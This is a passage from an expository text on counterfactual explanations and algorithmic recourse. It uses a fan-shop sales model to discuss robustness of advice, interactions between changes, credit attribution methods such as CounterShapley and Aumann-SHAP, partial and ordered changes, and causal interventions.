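Suppose the shop could instead advertise fans for drying laundry indoors. This use appeals to more people in cool weeks, so the last term of the formula becomes $-0.5vw$. At the forecast temperature, this campaign also needs $5,000, so a search that holds the temperature at its forecast rates the two campaigns equally. But at that budget, the laundry campaign sells 119 fans in the cold week and 121 in the warm one, instead of 109 and 131. Guaranteeing 120 fans in the cold week costs $5,200 instead of $8,670. With $6,000, the model predicts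 124 fans whatever the temperature.

To find such an interaction, engineers have to observe the process under different values of the noise. They can often set a noise factor during a test even though they can't in normal use. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, from a textbook on experimental design, describes a test of connectors for nylon tubes in car engines. The engineers wanted the connectors to be hard to pull off. They tried nine combinations of four control factors, each under eight combinations of storage time, temperature and humidity, for a total of 72 tests. A medium-tight fit between the parts almost removed the effect of humidity and also gave the strongest connection.

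The supplement praises Taguchi's aims but criticises his experiments. His 72 tests could not measure any interactions between the control factors, and a better design would have needed only 32.

A shop cannot set the weather, even for a test, but it could run each campaign over several weeks and compare how much sales vary. This is close to what Asilahijani and colleagues call a robustness experiment, though they prefer experiments that set the noise directly where possible. They also warn that the gain from reducing the effect of noise may be small. If the weather contributes as much to the standard deviation of sales as everything else together, removing its effect completely would reduce that standard deviation by only about 30%. If it contributes half as much, the reduction would be about 10%.

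### When conditions change before the person has finished

A person may need months to make the changes a counterfactual explanation suggests, and other things can change in the meantime. In *On the robustness of sparse counterfactual explanations to adverse perturbations*, Virgolin and Fracaros (2023) studied how much these disturbances matter. They distinguish disturbances to the inputs that an explanation changes from disturbances to the inputs it leaves alone.

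If an explanation requires an applicant to save $1,000, an unexpected bill that takes $100 of it is a setback to a changed input. Virgolin and Fracaros prove that any such setback undoes the nearest counterfactual, because the search would have chosen any point closer to the start that gave the wanted output. But the applicant can recover by saving for longer, so these setbacks affect how much effort the advice takes and can affect which advice is best. In one of the paper's examples, treating a patient's vitamin deficiency takes 3 units of effort and treating their blood pressure takes 4. The worst setback would add 2.5 units to the vitamin treatment and only 1 to the blood pressure treatment, which would then take less effort in total (5 units rather than 5.5).

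A disturbance to an input that the explanation does not change can be permanent. If inflation jumps, as it might in a financial crisis, a bank may stop making certain loans, and applicants cannot bring inflation back down by saving more.

Virgolin and Fracaros tested this on five datasets, covering credit risk, income, house prices, garment workers' productivity and reoffending. For each dataset, they wrote down which inputs the person could change and how far outside events might push each input. For example, savings might turn out 10% higher or lower than planned, and court delays might make a defendant up to two years older. They found counterfactuals for random forests and neural networks, and applied 100 random disturbances to each.

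The person could always make up for setbacks to the inputs that the counterfactual changed. Whether they could make up for setbacks to the other inputs depended on what they controlled. On the productivity data, where the researchers let the company change every input, it could make up for all of them. On the reoffending data, people often could not return to the original counterfactual. Some of them may have had another way to get the outcome they wanted, but this test did not count that.

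When the search had ignored possible disturbances, the total effort, including repairs, was typically five to ten times the original estimate, and on the income data it could exceed 100 times. Counterfactuals that allowed for disturbances took between one and seven times as much effort as ordinary ones if no disturbance occurred, but usually far less effort to repair if one did.

Allowing for setbacks to the changed inputs is easy, since the search only has to add the largest plausible setback to each change. For the inputs that stay the same, Virgolin and Fracaros sampled 64 possible disturbances and preferred counterfactuals that stayed valid under most of them. This was slower and less reliable, and it hardly helped on the credit data. The researchers estimated the sizes of all these disturbances themselves, so the multiples are better evidence that the required effort can rise sharply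 than of how much it would rise for real applicants.

### Guarding against small errors

Earlier work considered worst-case rather than random disturbances. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021) require advice to work for every person whose inputs lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded ones. They prove that, under common assumptions, advising the smallest change that would win approval never meets this requirement, however small $\epsilon$ is. That change takes a person exactly to the approval threshold, so some tiny disturbance can bring back the refusal.

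They confirmed this on five datasets about lending, income and reoffending. Disturbances between a hundredth and a millionth of a standard deviation could undo the advice. For age in the income data, a hundredth of a standard deviation is only about seven weeks. But these were the most damaging disturbances the researchers could find. Near a linear model's decision boundary, a random disturbance is as likely to help as to hurt.

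For a linear model whose inputs relate to one another linearly, the remedy is to aim for a higher score. In the fan shop's original formula, without the interaction, a two-degree drop in temperature always reduces sales by six fans, so the owner can aim for 126 and spend $6,500. In the new formula, cold also weakens the advertising, so the margin has to grow with the budget and the owner has to spend $8,670. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' method withstood every attack on their linear models. On neural networks it was reliable only for small disturbances, because its search could miss the worst case.

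A safety margin requires the applicant to make larger changes because of uncertainty that the applicant did not create. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore also propose training the lender's model to rely less on inputs that people can't change and to be almost linear near real cases. This training made it possible to find robust advice for many more people. Accuracy fell by at most 3% on two of the five datasets and did not fall on the other three.

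### Advice that expires

A fixed margin works only while conditions stay near their starting point. Incomes, prices and interest rates can drift steadily in one direction, and an applicant who needs three years to earn a degree will reapply in a different economy. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (De Toni, Teso and colleagues, 2024) proves that for any fixed margin, some trend will eventually make the advice fail, even if the lender never changes its model. Issuing new advice when the applicant returns may not help, because conditions will keep changing while the applicant follows it.

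Their solution samples many possible future states for the person from a model of how the inputs change over time. It then finds the state in which the current advice performs worst, adjusts the advice to do better there, and repeats this until the advice works in all the sampled states.

De Toni and colleagues compared this method with others that include a safety margin but ignore time. They added artificial trends to three datasets, on loans, income and reoffending. All the methods learned from the first 50 time steps. For the loan data, the table shows how much of the advice would still work if people finished following it at later steps.

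| Time step | Best method that ignores time | Method that forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92% | 82% |
| 60 | 65% | 89% |
| 70 | 66% | 84% |
| 100 | 39% | 72% |

The forecasting method did better partly because its advice included changes to income, which the other methods tended to leave out. Applicants could change both their income and their savings, but only income followed a trend.

These results are less secure than they look from the averages. The 72% at step 100 has a standard deviation of 41 percentage points across ten runs, so the method must have done very badly in some of them. On the reoffending data, it had fallen behind the best alternative by step 100, 78% to 87%, because it underestimated the trend. With a perfect model of the trend, it beat all the alternatives. On the income data, it roughly matched the best alternative. No public dataset follows real applicants who receive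 such advice and apply again, so nobody has tested the method on real changes over time.

People seeking a loan or a job also can't control the other applicants. If a university advises every rejected candidate to raise their test score by 20 points and many do so, the standard for admission rises too. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon and Radanović (2025) model how recommendations change the pool of future applicants when places are limited. They train a system to give advice that stays valid for a set period, so people have time to act on it before reapplying.

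### Fixed traits missing from the data

An analyst can hold age constant only if the data include it. Yan and Wang (2023), in *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a model that predicts sleep stages from breathing. In their example, it classifies a 60-year-old as awake, and someone asks what breathing pattern would have led to "deep sleep". Older people tend to breathe less regularly at night and to lie awake more, so an ordinary search may return the breathing of a 50-year-old, which the person could match only by being younger.

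Yan and Wang's method, CounTS, first estimates hidden traits such as age from the breathing signal and the predicted sleep stage. It then holds these estimates constant while it searches for a different signal that would produce the desired prediction. Errors in the estimates can therefore make the advice less reliable. Yan and Wang prove that CounTS can recover the effect of changing the signal, assuming their diagram of how the variables influence one another is correct.

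In one test on artificial data, only the first six of 12 inputs affected the outcome, so a good explanation would change those and leave the rest alone. CounTS changed the relevant inputs 1.33 times as much as the irrelevant ones, compared with 1.25 times for the next best method, but its counterfactuals produced the wanted prediction in only 70% of cases, against 79% for that method. On a second artificial dataset, its changes were again slightly better placed but came less close to the target. The advantage is small, and a user who needs the prediction to change might reasonably prefer the older method.

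### Why show inputs that nobody can change?

An explanation can include uncontrollable inputs even when the advice leaves them out. Virgolin and Fracaros give two reasons to look for small changes. One is to keep the effort low, and the other is to learn how the model behaves near a particular case, for instance to judge whether it is fair. Only the first reason requires limiting the changes to inputs that the person controls.

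Letting the search change an uncontrollable input can reveal discrimination. If the search in the 2017 law-school experiment had held race fixed, it would have hidden the network's dependence on race.

Changing a variable that nobody can control can also expose an error in the data. Suppose a lender's file wrongly attributes someone else's loan default to an applicant. Nobody can undo a past default, so a restricted search holds it fixed and may return a counterfactual in which the applicant has several thousand dollars more in savings. A counterfactual that removed the default would show the applicant what to correct.

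Sometimes the explanation is bad luck. Suppose the shop's manager spent $5,000 on advertising, based on the forecast, and the week turned out two degrees colder than forecast. The model predicts 109 fans for that week. If only advertising can change, the counterfactual is another $3,670 of spending, which makes the manager look careless. If only the temperature can change, the counterfactual is the forecast temperature, so the original plan would have worked had the forecast been right. The owner needs to know this before blaming the manager or changing the budget. This kind of explanation could also help rejected loan applicants. De Toni and colleagues mention borrowers who stop applying because they expect another refusal. If high interest rates caused the first refusal, some of these borrowers might do better to wait and try again.

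Forel and colleagues developed a method that explains why a planning system recommends one decision over an alternative, such as the company's usual practice. It keeps both decisions fixed and looks for the smallest change in circumstances that would favour the alternative. In their example, a system recommends a new delivery route through downtown Los Angeles. The company's usual route would have been the best one if the trip had taken place in the early morning instead of at midday. Nobody can change the time of day, but a dispatcher can judge whether this reason makes sense and keep using the usual route for early deliveries.

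A *relative* explanation is a change in the uncontrollable variables that would make an alternative better than the recommendation, while an *absolute* explanation would make it better than every other option as well. Suppose the fan shop usually spends $4,000 on advertising, and the system recommends $5,000 as the cheapest way to reach 120 fans. If the week were two degrees warmer than forecast, $4,000 would also reach the target and would be cheaper, so the warmer temperature is a relative explanation. It is not an absolute one, because $2,800 would also be enough. At 0.8 degrees above the forecast, $4,000 is the cheapest budget that works, so that temperature is an absolute explanation.

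Sometimes no such explanation exists. If the usual practice would have cost more than the recommendation in every past case the system draws on, the method cannot find circumstances that favour the usual practice. That is a good reason to give it up, at least if the past cases cover the conditions the company expects to face.

### One explanation or two?

Understanding a decision and acting on it require different searches, so one proposal is to give people two explanations. One could change any input, and the other could change only the inputs that the person controls. This takes little extra work because it only requires running the same search twice with different limits, and a single explanation no longer has to serve both purposes.

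The unrestricted search returns the nearest change, however, so it may miss the influence of race if a slightly higher income is closer. Someone who suspects discrimination would learn more from a search in which only race can change. If changing race changes the decision, the model depends on race, but even if it doesn't, other inputs such as postcode may still stand in for race. The same kind of search can test an excuse. With no extra advertising, the fan shop would have needed a week 6.7 degrees warmer than forecast to sell 120 fans, so a manager who did not advertise can't reasonably blame a forecast that was one degree out.

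Two explanations also take longer to read, and people may act on the wrong one. Clear labels would reduce this risk. Even so, the case for two explanations is much stronger for a refused loan, which the applicant may want to challenge, than for next week's advertising budget. For the budget, one recommendation with its assumptions is more useful, such as spending $5,000 if the forecast holds, with about 109 sales expected if the week is two degrees colder.

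## Do two changes strengthen or weaken each other?

The fan shop's advertising sold more fans in warm weeks than in cold ones. Two inputs that the owner controls can affect each other in the same way. Suppose people who see an advertisement are more likely to notice a lower price, so that, with the weather as forecast, the model is

$$f(u, v) = 100 + 6u + 4v + 2uv$$

As before, $u$ is the price cut in dollars and $v$ is extra advertising in thousands of dollars. A $2 price cut alone raises the prediction from 100 to 112, and $2,000 of advertising alone raises it to 108. These gains add up to 20 fans, but making both changes raises the prediction by 28, to 128. The other eight fans are the interaction:

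$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{price only}) - f(\text{advertising only}) + f(\text{neither}) = 128 - 112 - 108 + 100 = 8$$

The last term is there because subtracting both single predictions takes away the starting 100 fans twice.

A negative result means the changes weaken each other. If the last term of the model were $-2uv$, sales with both changes would be 112 fans, the same as with the price cut alone, so the advertising money would be wasted. This could happen if the advertisements mostly reached people whom the lower price would have attracted anyway.

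An interaction depends on the particular changes made, as well as on which two inputs change. In the first model, the interaction between a $1 price cut and $1,000 of advertising is two fans instead of eight. The interaction also depends on which output we measure. In the shop's original model, $100 + 6u + 4v$, the separate effects on the number of fans always add up, so the interaction is zero for that output. But a $2 price cut and $2,000 of advertising together bring the prediction to exactly 120, and neither does so alone. If we instead measure an output that is 1 when the shop reaches its target and 0 when it doesn't, the interaction between these changes is 1.

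### Comparing single and joint changes

Kinjo proposes using CET-X to study interactions, by comparing counterfactuals that change one exogenous variable with counterfactuals that change several.

Kinjo ran three versions of the counterfactual explanation for forecasts of Google searches for sake. When only searches for Japanese cuisine could change, the suggested values rose steadily from the start of the period. When only searches for hot pot could change, they rose mainly towards the end. Kinjo interprets this as Japanese cuisine shaping long-term habits, while hot pot has a quick effect that may come from the season or a passing mood. When both could change, the suggested values for cuisine started low and then stayed high, while those for hot pot started high. In the later periods, the hot pot values were lower than when only hot pot could change. Kinjo concludes that such comparisons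 help explain how the two variables interact.

The single searches suggest when each variable matters, but the lower value for hot pot is not evidence of an interaction. The original fan model, which has no interaction, shows why. To sell 120 fans, the owner needs a price cut of $3.33 without advertising, or $5,000 of advertising without a price cut. The nearest joint solution is a cut of $2.31 and $1,540 of advertising. Both changes are smaller than they would be alone because each provides only part of the required increase in sales.

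Pharmacologists have the same problem when they test whether two drugs strengthen each other. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* (Roell, Reif and Motsinger-Reif, 2017) describes Loewe's "sham mixture", a thought experiment that mixes a drug with itself. Half a dose from one bottle and half from another work as well as a full dose from either. Each bottle supplies less than it would alone, but this doesn't show that the two halves strengthen each other, because a drug can't interact with itself.

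Loewe's benchmark converts one drug into an equivalent amount of the other. In the fan shop, $3.33 off the price sells as many extra fans as $5,000 of advertising, so each dollar off is worth $1,500 of advertising. The joint solution's price cut of $2.31 is then worth about $3,460, and adding the $1,540 of actual advertising gives $5,000. The combination needs exactly as much as advertising alone would. In general, if amounts $A$ and $B$ reach the target separately and amounts $a$ and $b$ reach it together, there is no interaction when

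$$\frac{a}{A} + \frac{b}{B} = 1$$

A sum below 1 means the changes strengthen each other, and a sum above 1 means they weaken each other. The table applies this to three versions of the fan model. The single solutions are the same in all three, because the interaction term disappears when either input stays at zero.

| Last term of the model | Price cut alone | Advertising alone | Nearest joint solution | Sum |
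|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.33 | $5,000 | $2.31 and $1,540 | 1.00 |
| $+2uv$ | $3.33 | $5,000 | $1.65 and $1,380 | 0.77 |
| $-0.5uv$ | $3.33 | $5,000 | $2.74 and $1,350 | 1.09 |

In the last row, the two changes weaken each other, but each is still smaller than it would be if made alone. Joint changes are smaller than single ones in every row, so this comparison alone can't show whether two changes strengthen or weaken each other.

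### Which benchmark?

Loewe's benchmark can disagree with the calculation at the start of this section. Suppose the shop hands out blue and green leaflets that differ only in colour, and its sales are $100 + 5(b + g)^2$, with $b$ and $g$ in thousands. A thousand leaflets of either colour bring sales to 105, and a thousand of each bring them to 120, so the first calculation gives an interaction of 10 fans. Loewe's sum is 1, meaning no interaction, because 2,000 leaflets of one colour would also bring sales to 120. The results differ because the second thousand leaflets add more sales than the first thousand, whatever their colour, and only the first calculation counts this as an interaction. That calculation is better for finding out whether doing both is worth more than the two separate results suggest, while Loewe's is better for finding out whether mixing two different inputs has any advantage.

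Simple addition also works badly for probabilities. If two drugs each kill 60% of cells, together they can't kill 120%. Roell and colleagues describe a second benchmark, Bliss independence, in which the second drug kills 60% of the cells that the first leaves alive, for a total of 84%. The same applies to a model that predicts a loan applicant's chance of approval. If two changes each raise it from zero to 60%, and together they raise it to 84%, the interaction is −36 percentage points under simple addition and zero under Bliss independence. Critics of Bliss independence object that it fails the sham-mixture test. Loewe's benchmark assumes a constant rate of exchange between the two drugs, which some researchers think is rare. Interactions are still meaningful, but whoever reports one has to choose the benchmark first, a point also emphasized in *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models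 for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma*.

Loewe's sum is hard to apply to the sake forecasts. Each variable can change in four months, so there is no single amount of "hot pot" to convert into an amount of "Japanese cuisine". It would be easier to take the changes from the joint search and run the forecasting model four times: with both variables changed, with each one changed alone, and with neither changed. Adding and subtracting the forecasts, as in the fan shop example, would then give the interaction for each month without another search.

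The low starting value for Japanese cuisine in the joint search is harder to explain by the variables sharing the change needed to reach the target. But even if the model had no interactions, the search might lower one variable early to avoid overshooting the target in an intermediate month. A neural network may also have several answers that are almost equally good. Kinjo's nonlinear simulation would be a better place to test the comparison because its true interactions are known. It contains terms that multiply past values of the series by the exogenous variables.

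### Dividing the credit for a joint change

Of the 28 extra fans the owner sold after making both changes, the price cut alone accounts for 12 and the advertising alone for 8. The other 8 sold only because the owner did both.

Game theorists have a general way to separate such gains. Let $V(T)$ be the gain in the prediction from making only the changes in a set $T$. The part of the gain that belongs to a set $S$ as a whole, and to no smaller set within it, is

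$$\phi_S = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S| - |T|}\, V(T)$$

These amounts are called Harsanyi dividends. For two changes, the dividend is the gain from making both minus the gains from making each alone, which gave eight fans earlier. For three, it is the total gain, minus the gains from the three pairs, plus the gains from the three single changes. The dividends of all the sets add up to the total gain, which here is 12 + 8 + 8 = 28.

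The simplest rule divides each dividend equally among the changes that produced it, which credits the price cut with 16 fans and the advertising with 12. Each share equals the change's average contribution over all the orders in which the owner could make the changes. For example, the price cut adds 12 fans if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 16.

Meulemeester, De Oliveira and Martens (2023), in *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values*, use this rule in a method called CounterShapley. It resembles SHAP but starts from the factual prediction instead of the average prediction, so the credits add up to the difference between the factual and counterfactual predictions. They compare it with a faster "greedy" method, which repeatedly makes the remaining change that raises the prediction most and credits that change with the increase. In the fan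 shop, the greedy method cuts the price first because that is the stronger change. It credits the price with 12 fans and the advertising with 16, because it assigns the whole interaction to the second change. The two methods give the same credits when a model has no interactions.

Percentage shares of the credit can hide how much two changes depend on each other. In Meulemeester and colleagues' main example, a credit-card applicant would be approved if they were 28 instead of 20 and earned $4,000 instead of $1,200. Approval requires a score of 0.50, and the two changes together raise the model's score from 0.20 to 0.95. CounterShapley gives the salary 53.3% of the credit and age 46.7%. The two effects don't add up independently, but the percentages would look the same if they did. The salary change alone leaves the score below 0.50, so it adds less than 0.30, and the percentages imply that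 the age change alone adds 0.05 less than the salary change does. The interaction must therefore account for more than 0.20 of the total gain of 0.75. Meulemeester and colleagues also propose a "constellation chart" that shows the score for every combination of changes. For two or three changes, this is more useful than the percentages because it shows what happens if the applicant makes only some of them. The number of combinations doubles with each additional change, so ten changes need 1,024 predictions.

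### Credit that follows the path of the change

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, object that an equal split ignores how the interaction builds up between the factual input and the counterfactual. Take the function $u^2v$, and let both inputs go from 0 to 1. Neither change has any effect alone, so the whole gain of 1 is interaction, and an equal split gives each input one half. Now let both inputs rise together at the same rate, so that $u = v = \tau$ at every moment. The credit for each input is the sum of the small increases that come from its own movement:

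$$\int_0^1 2\tau \cdot \tau \, d\tau = \frac{2}{3} \;\text{ for } u, \qquad \int_0^1 \tau^2 \, d\tau = \frac{1}{3} \;\text{ for } v$$

The input $u$ gets more because it enters the formula squared.

To calculate such shares for any model, Aumann-SHAP divides each input's change into $m$ equal steps and treats every step as a separate change. It averages each step's contribution over all possible orders of the steps, then adds up the contributions for each input. One step per input gives the equal split. In this example, $u$'s share is 7/12 with two steps and approaches 2/3 as $m$ increases. The prediction depends only on how many steps each input has moved, so the calculation doesn't have to go through every order. This makes it manageable for a few inputs, but the amount of computation still grows quickly with the number of inputs that interact.

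Belahcen and Mussard describe the split that follows the straight path as the ground truth and the equal split as biased. That holds only if the straight path is the right one. If someone changes one of $u$ and $v$ completely before changing the other, the whole gain arrives with the second change. The equal split is the average of the results from the two possible orders. The straight path is also a convention, since few people would raise both inputs at exactly the same rate. For the fan shop's term $2uv$, the choice makes no difference, because both methods give each input four fans.

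Using German credit data, Belahcen and Mussard studied a refused applicant whose score would rise by 0.657 after four changes. The interaction between having a checking account and having a better credit history accounts for 0.132 of this rise. An equal split gives each input 0.066, while Aumann-SHAP gives the checking account 0.114 and the credit history 0.018. (The paper's text describes the credit history's share as negative, but its table shows a positive number.) Together with similar shifts in the other interactions, this difference moves credit history from second to third place among the four inputs.

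The unequal shares in this example are hard to interpret. A yes-or-no input has no halfway value, so Belahcen and Mussard blend the predictions for yes and no. If both inputs in an interaction are yes-or-no, as their description of this applicant suggests, blending should give equal shares. The unequal shares may mean that the calculation used in-between values that no applicant could have.

Aumann-SHAP and the equal split ranked the inputs in a different order of importance for 17 of the 138 applicants (12.3%).

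In their heart-disease example, the path from a patient without the disease to one with it changes three inputs: cholesterol, maximum heart rate and a measurement from an exercise test. Cholesterol's share of the three-way interaction changes sign, from +0.0034 under an equal split to −0.0044 under Aumann-SHAP. Belahcen and Mussard warn that the equal split could direct treatment at the wrong factor. But the whole three-way interaction is only 0.0103, about one percentage point of predicted risk, and it excludes cholesterol's own effect and its interaction with each of the other two inputs. To see how lower cholesterol would change the prediction, a doctor should lower the cholesterol value and rerun the model.

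### Changes that need each other

The owner can't tell from shares of credit whether one of the changes would be enough alone. Fernández-Loría and colleagues address this by requiring an explanation to be *irreducible*, meaning that no smaller part of it would change the decision. In the model with the $2uv$ term, a $2 price cut and $2,000 of advertising are irreducible for a target of 120, because the price cut alone reaches only 112 and the advertising alone only 108. For a target of 110, the price cut would be enough, so the explanation should leave out the advertising.

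Two changes can both be necessary even if they don't interact. In the original fan model, reaching 120 takes the same two changes, although their effects are only added together. Irreducible changes can also be larger than necessary. With the $2uv$ term, the two changes overshoot the target by eight fans, so the owner could make both smaller but couldn't drop either.

A large interaction may not matter to the decision at all. Take again Fernández-Loría and colleagues' system that says yes if either of two conditions holds. It works by checking whether this score is at least 1:

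$$A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

All three inputs are 1, so the score is 22. Applying SHAP to this score instead of the decision gives the third input the largest share (10, versus 6 for each of the others) because it multiplies their effects, even though the third input can't change the decision.

Their algorithm checks every smaller combination of changes to make sure that an explanation is irreducible. Dropping one change at a time isn't enough for a complicated model, because dropping two changes together might work even when dropping either one alone fails. A related approach identifies only which inputs would have to change and leaves the new values open. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) shows that the smallest sets of inputs found this way are the same as the smallest sets in counterfactual explanations that also specify the values. An analyst can therefore find out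 which inputs must change together before deciding how far to change them.

People who need two changes together are easy to miss when an audit tests inputs one at a time, since all their responsiveness scores are zero. The opposite mistake is to assume that every change in a joint counterfactual helps by itself. Suppose the shop's fans are expensive, and advertising at the regular price mainly draws attention to this:

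$$f(u, v) = 100 + 6u - 2v + 3uv$$

The nearest way to reach sales of 120 is to cut the price by $2.33 and spend about $1,210 on advertising. The same advertising without the price cut would reduce sales to about 98, so an owner who sees only the combined change might wrongly conclude that advertising increases sales on its own.

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) left counterfactual explanations out of one of their tests, which was about whether a model's output would rise if one input rose and everything else stayed the same. They left them out because a counterfactual may not change that input at all, and if it changes several inputs, their combined effect may differ in direction from the effect of that input alone. A simple remedy is to show the prediction for each change alone next to the prediction for all of them together.

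### Following only part of the advice

People may make only some of the changes, even if they know that all of them are necessary. An applicant advised to pay off four credit cards may have enough money to pay off only two. Another might hope that a raise of $800 a month is enough when the explanation specified $1,000, and a third might think the listed changes are alternatives. *Iterative Partial Fulfillment of Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhou, 2023) studies what happens when such people apply again, receive new advice, follow part of it, and continue until the model approves them.

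If the method always finds the nearest counterfactual, partial steps do no harm. Zhou proves that, when distance is the sum of the separate changes to each input, moving towards the nearest counterfactual does not change which one is nearest. If another were closer from the halfway point, the route to it through that point would be shorter than the route to the original counterfactual, which then could not have been the nearest. The total distance can even fall, because some methods recommend changes well beyond the approval threshold, and a person who moves in steps can stop as soon as the model approves them.

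This guarantee depends on how the method measures distance. With the squared distance in the original fan model, the advice stays the same if the owner makes half of each change. But if the owner makes the whole price cut of $2.31, postpones the advertising, and then asks again, the advice changes even though the model hasn't. The nearest solution is now to cut the price by another $0.71 and spend only $470 on advertising.

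Methods that don't always find the nearest counterfactual can do much worse. In one of Zhou's examples, a lender's model approves people with $10,000 in savings and $1,000 in debt, and also people with $40,000 in savings and $4,000 in debt. An applicant has $20,000 in savings and $2,000 in debt. A gradient search recommends the higher pair, and the applicant gets halfway, to $30,000 and $3,000. The search then recommends the lower pair, and getting halfway there returns the applicant to $20,000 and $2,000. If they keep completing half of each recommendation, they will alternate between these two positions forever.

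Recommendations from a random search can also reverse. Zhou considers a person midway between two equally good targets who repeatedly goes halfway towards whichever one the search recommends. The search is more likely to choose the closer target each time, but there is still a 42% chance that at least one recommendation undoes earlier progress. In a simulation with five targets, going halfway each time took about ten times as much effort as following the first recommendation completely.

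Results on real data were more mixed. Zhou trained random forests on census income data and German credit data, then used the program DiCE to generate advice with three kinds of search. Simulated applicants followed between 10% and 90% of each recommendation, for up to 30 rounds. Most who followed at least 30% eventually succeeded. On the income data, two of the searches could require up to 80% more effort than full compliance when applicants followed 30% or 50% of the advice and chose among 20 suggestions partly or wholly at random. On the credit data, the same two searches required less effort when applicants followed less of the advice, probably because the recommendations went further than necessary. The effort comparisons include only people for whom every method succeeded, so they leave out anyone who got stuck.

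A lender could reduce the problem by recording the advice it gives each applicant and repeating it as long as it still works. Zhou doubts that storing earlier counterfactuals would fix gradient searches in general, because models with many inputs can have very many places where such a search gets stuck. But repeating the advice an applicant has already received is simpler, and it would at least stop the lender from contradicting itself.

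### The order of the changes

For a fixed model, the final prediction depends only on the final inputs, so the model predicts 128 fans after both changes whether the fan shop's owner cuts the price or buys advertising first. The order affects only the prediction after the first change, which is 112 fans if the owner starts with the price cut and 108 if the owner starts with advertising. This difference matters to an owner who may have to stop after one change.

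Order matters more when changing one input also changes another. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020) call this "interaction" too in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, but it differs from the interaction measured above. For example, the effects of job skill and income on a loan decision might add up, even though better job skills also lead to a higher income. Someone who improves their skills first may then need to do little or nothing more to raise their income.

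Their method, OrdCE, chooses the changes and their order together. It uses a matrix $M$, in which $M_{ij}$ is how much input $j$ rises when input $i$ rises by one unit. If $a_k$ is the total change that the $k$th input in the order needs, the part that the person still has to bring about is

$$\Delta_k = a_k - \sum_{l < k} M_{lk}\, \Delta_l$$

The sum is the contribution of the earlier changes. The method adds up the sizes of all the $\Delta_k$, scaled so that different inputs are comparable, and combines the result with an ordinary measure of distance. A standard solver then looks for the set and order of changes that give the lowest total.

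In an artificial loan example, an ordinary search recommended raising income by 5 units, while OrdCE recommended raising job skill by 1 and then income by 6. One unit of job skill raises income by 6 here, so the first change produces the second. A search for the fewest or smallest changes would miss this advice because it would count the rise in income as a separate effort.

Another of their examples shows a weakness in OrdCE. An applicant needs 4 more units of income, 1 more hour of work a day and 3 more units of health. Each extra hour of work raises income by 4 and lowers health by 0.5. If the applicant increases their hours first, their income rises by the 4 units they need, but they then have to improve their health by 3.5 units. If they improve their health first, OrdCE counts only 3 units, so it selects that order, even though the extra hour of work then lowers their health by 0.5.

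The saving comes from assuming that a later change does not affect an input the person has already changed. A real applicant who gets healthier and then starts working longer hours would presumably lose some of that health, ending up 2.5 units healthier instead of 3, and the lender might refuse them. The assumption is reasonable for a lasting achievement, such as a degree, but health needs continuing effort. For inputs like health, the advice should include the effort of maintaining the earlier change while the person makes the later ones.

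## Will the change work in the world as it does in the model?

The fan shop's model predicts sales of 120 if the owner cuts the price by $3.33 and nothing else changes. Actual sales may differ for two reasons. A competitor may respond with its own price cut. Or past price cuts may have happened to fall in weeks when more people wanted fans, so the model may overestimate how much a lower price increases sales. Limiting the search to controllable inputs solves neither problem, because the search checks its answer only against the model.

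### When other inputs respond

Suppose the model includes $r$, the competitor's price cut in dollars, and each of those dollars costs the shop three fans:

$$f(u, r) = 100 + 6u - 3r$$

The owner can't set $r$, so a restricted search holds it at zero and returns a price cut of $3.33. But if the competitor matches half of every cut, each dollar off gains the shop only 4.5 fans. Sales then reach 115, and the owner would need a cut of $4.44 to sell 120. The recommended cut is then too small because the search holds the competitor's price fixed when it actually responds to the shop's price. Holding the weather fixed causes no such error, because the weather doesn't respond to the price of fans.

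A *structural causal model* describes such responses. Each variable has an equation that calculates it from its direct causes and a term for everything the model leaves out. An *intervention* replaces one of these equations with a chosen value, and the remaining equations determine how the other variables respond.

Karimi and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, which adds up to $200,000. If savings stay fixed, the applicant needs a salary of $100,000. But suppose that people save 30% of their salary. The effect of a raise to $85,000 then takes three steps to work out:

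1. Thirty percent of the present salary is $22,500, so the other $2,500 of the applicant's savings came from somewhere else.
2. The intervention sets the salary to $85,000.
3. Savings become 30% of the new salary plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

The new total is $85,000 plus five times $28,000, which is exactly $225,000. A raise of about 13% is therefore enough, rather than the one-third raise in the plain counterfactual. The larger raise would also secure the loan, but an applicant who thinks $100,000 is out of reach might not try.

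Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, a person who acts on a plain counterfactual ends up at the recommended point only if no other input depends on the inputs they change. In the loan example, savings meet this condition, so adding $5,000 to them would work as predicted, but salary doesn't. Recommending changes only to inputs that meet the condition would be safe, but it would rule out advice to look for a better-paid job.

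Ignoring how other inputs respond to a change makes the advice too demanding in the loan example. It can also make the advice fail, as in the paper's rice example, where a team wants a better harvest. A counterfactual might recommend a paddy at a higher altitude and assume the temperature stays the same. But the air is colder there, which may cancel the benefit and leave even the predicted yield unchanged. A greenhouse would keep the temperature constant, but the counterfactual doesn't account for building one, because its distance measure adds nothing for an input that stays the same.

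Their alternative searches over interventions instead of input values:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(x_{do(a)}\big) \in Y$$

Here $x_{do(a)}$ is the list of inputs after the person takes the actions $a$ and everything else responds. For the same loan applicant, the nearest plain counterfactual was the extra $5,000 in savings. Karimi and colleagues scaled each change by the input's range and found that this one was about twice as large as the $10,000 raise.

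An intervention can also add to a variable without switching off its usual causes. Suppose a raise to $80,000 increases the applicant's savings to $26,500, and a $2,500 gift from their family brings them to the $29,000 they need. An analyst who assumes the applicant must set their savings directly would count a change of $4,000, including the $1,500 that came from the raise. Some actions can only add to a variable. For example, a dose of insulin raises a patient's insulin level without disabling the body's own regulation of it.

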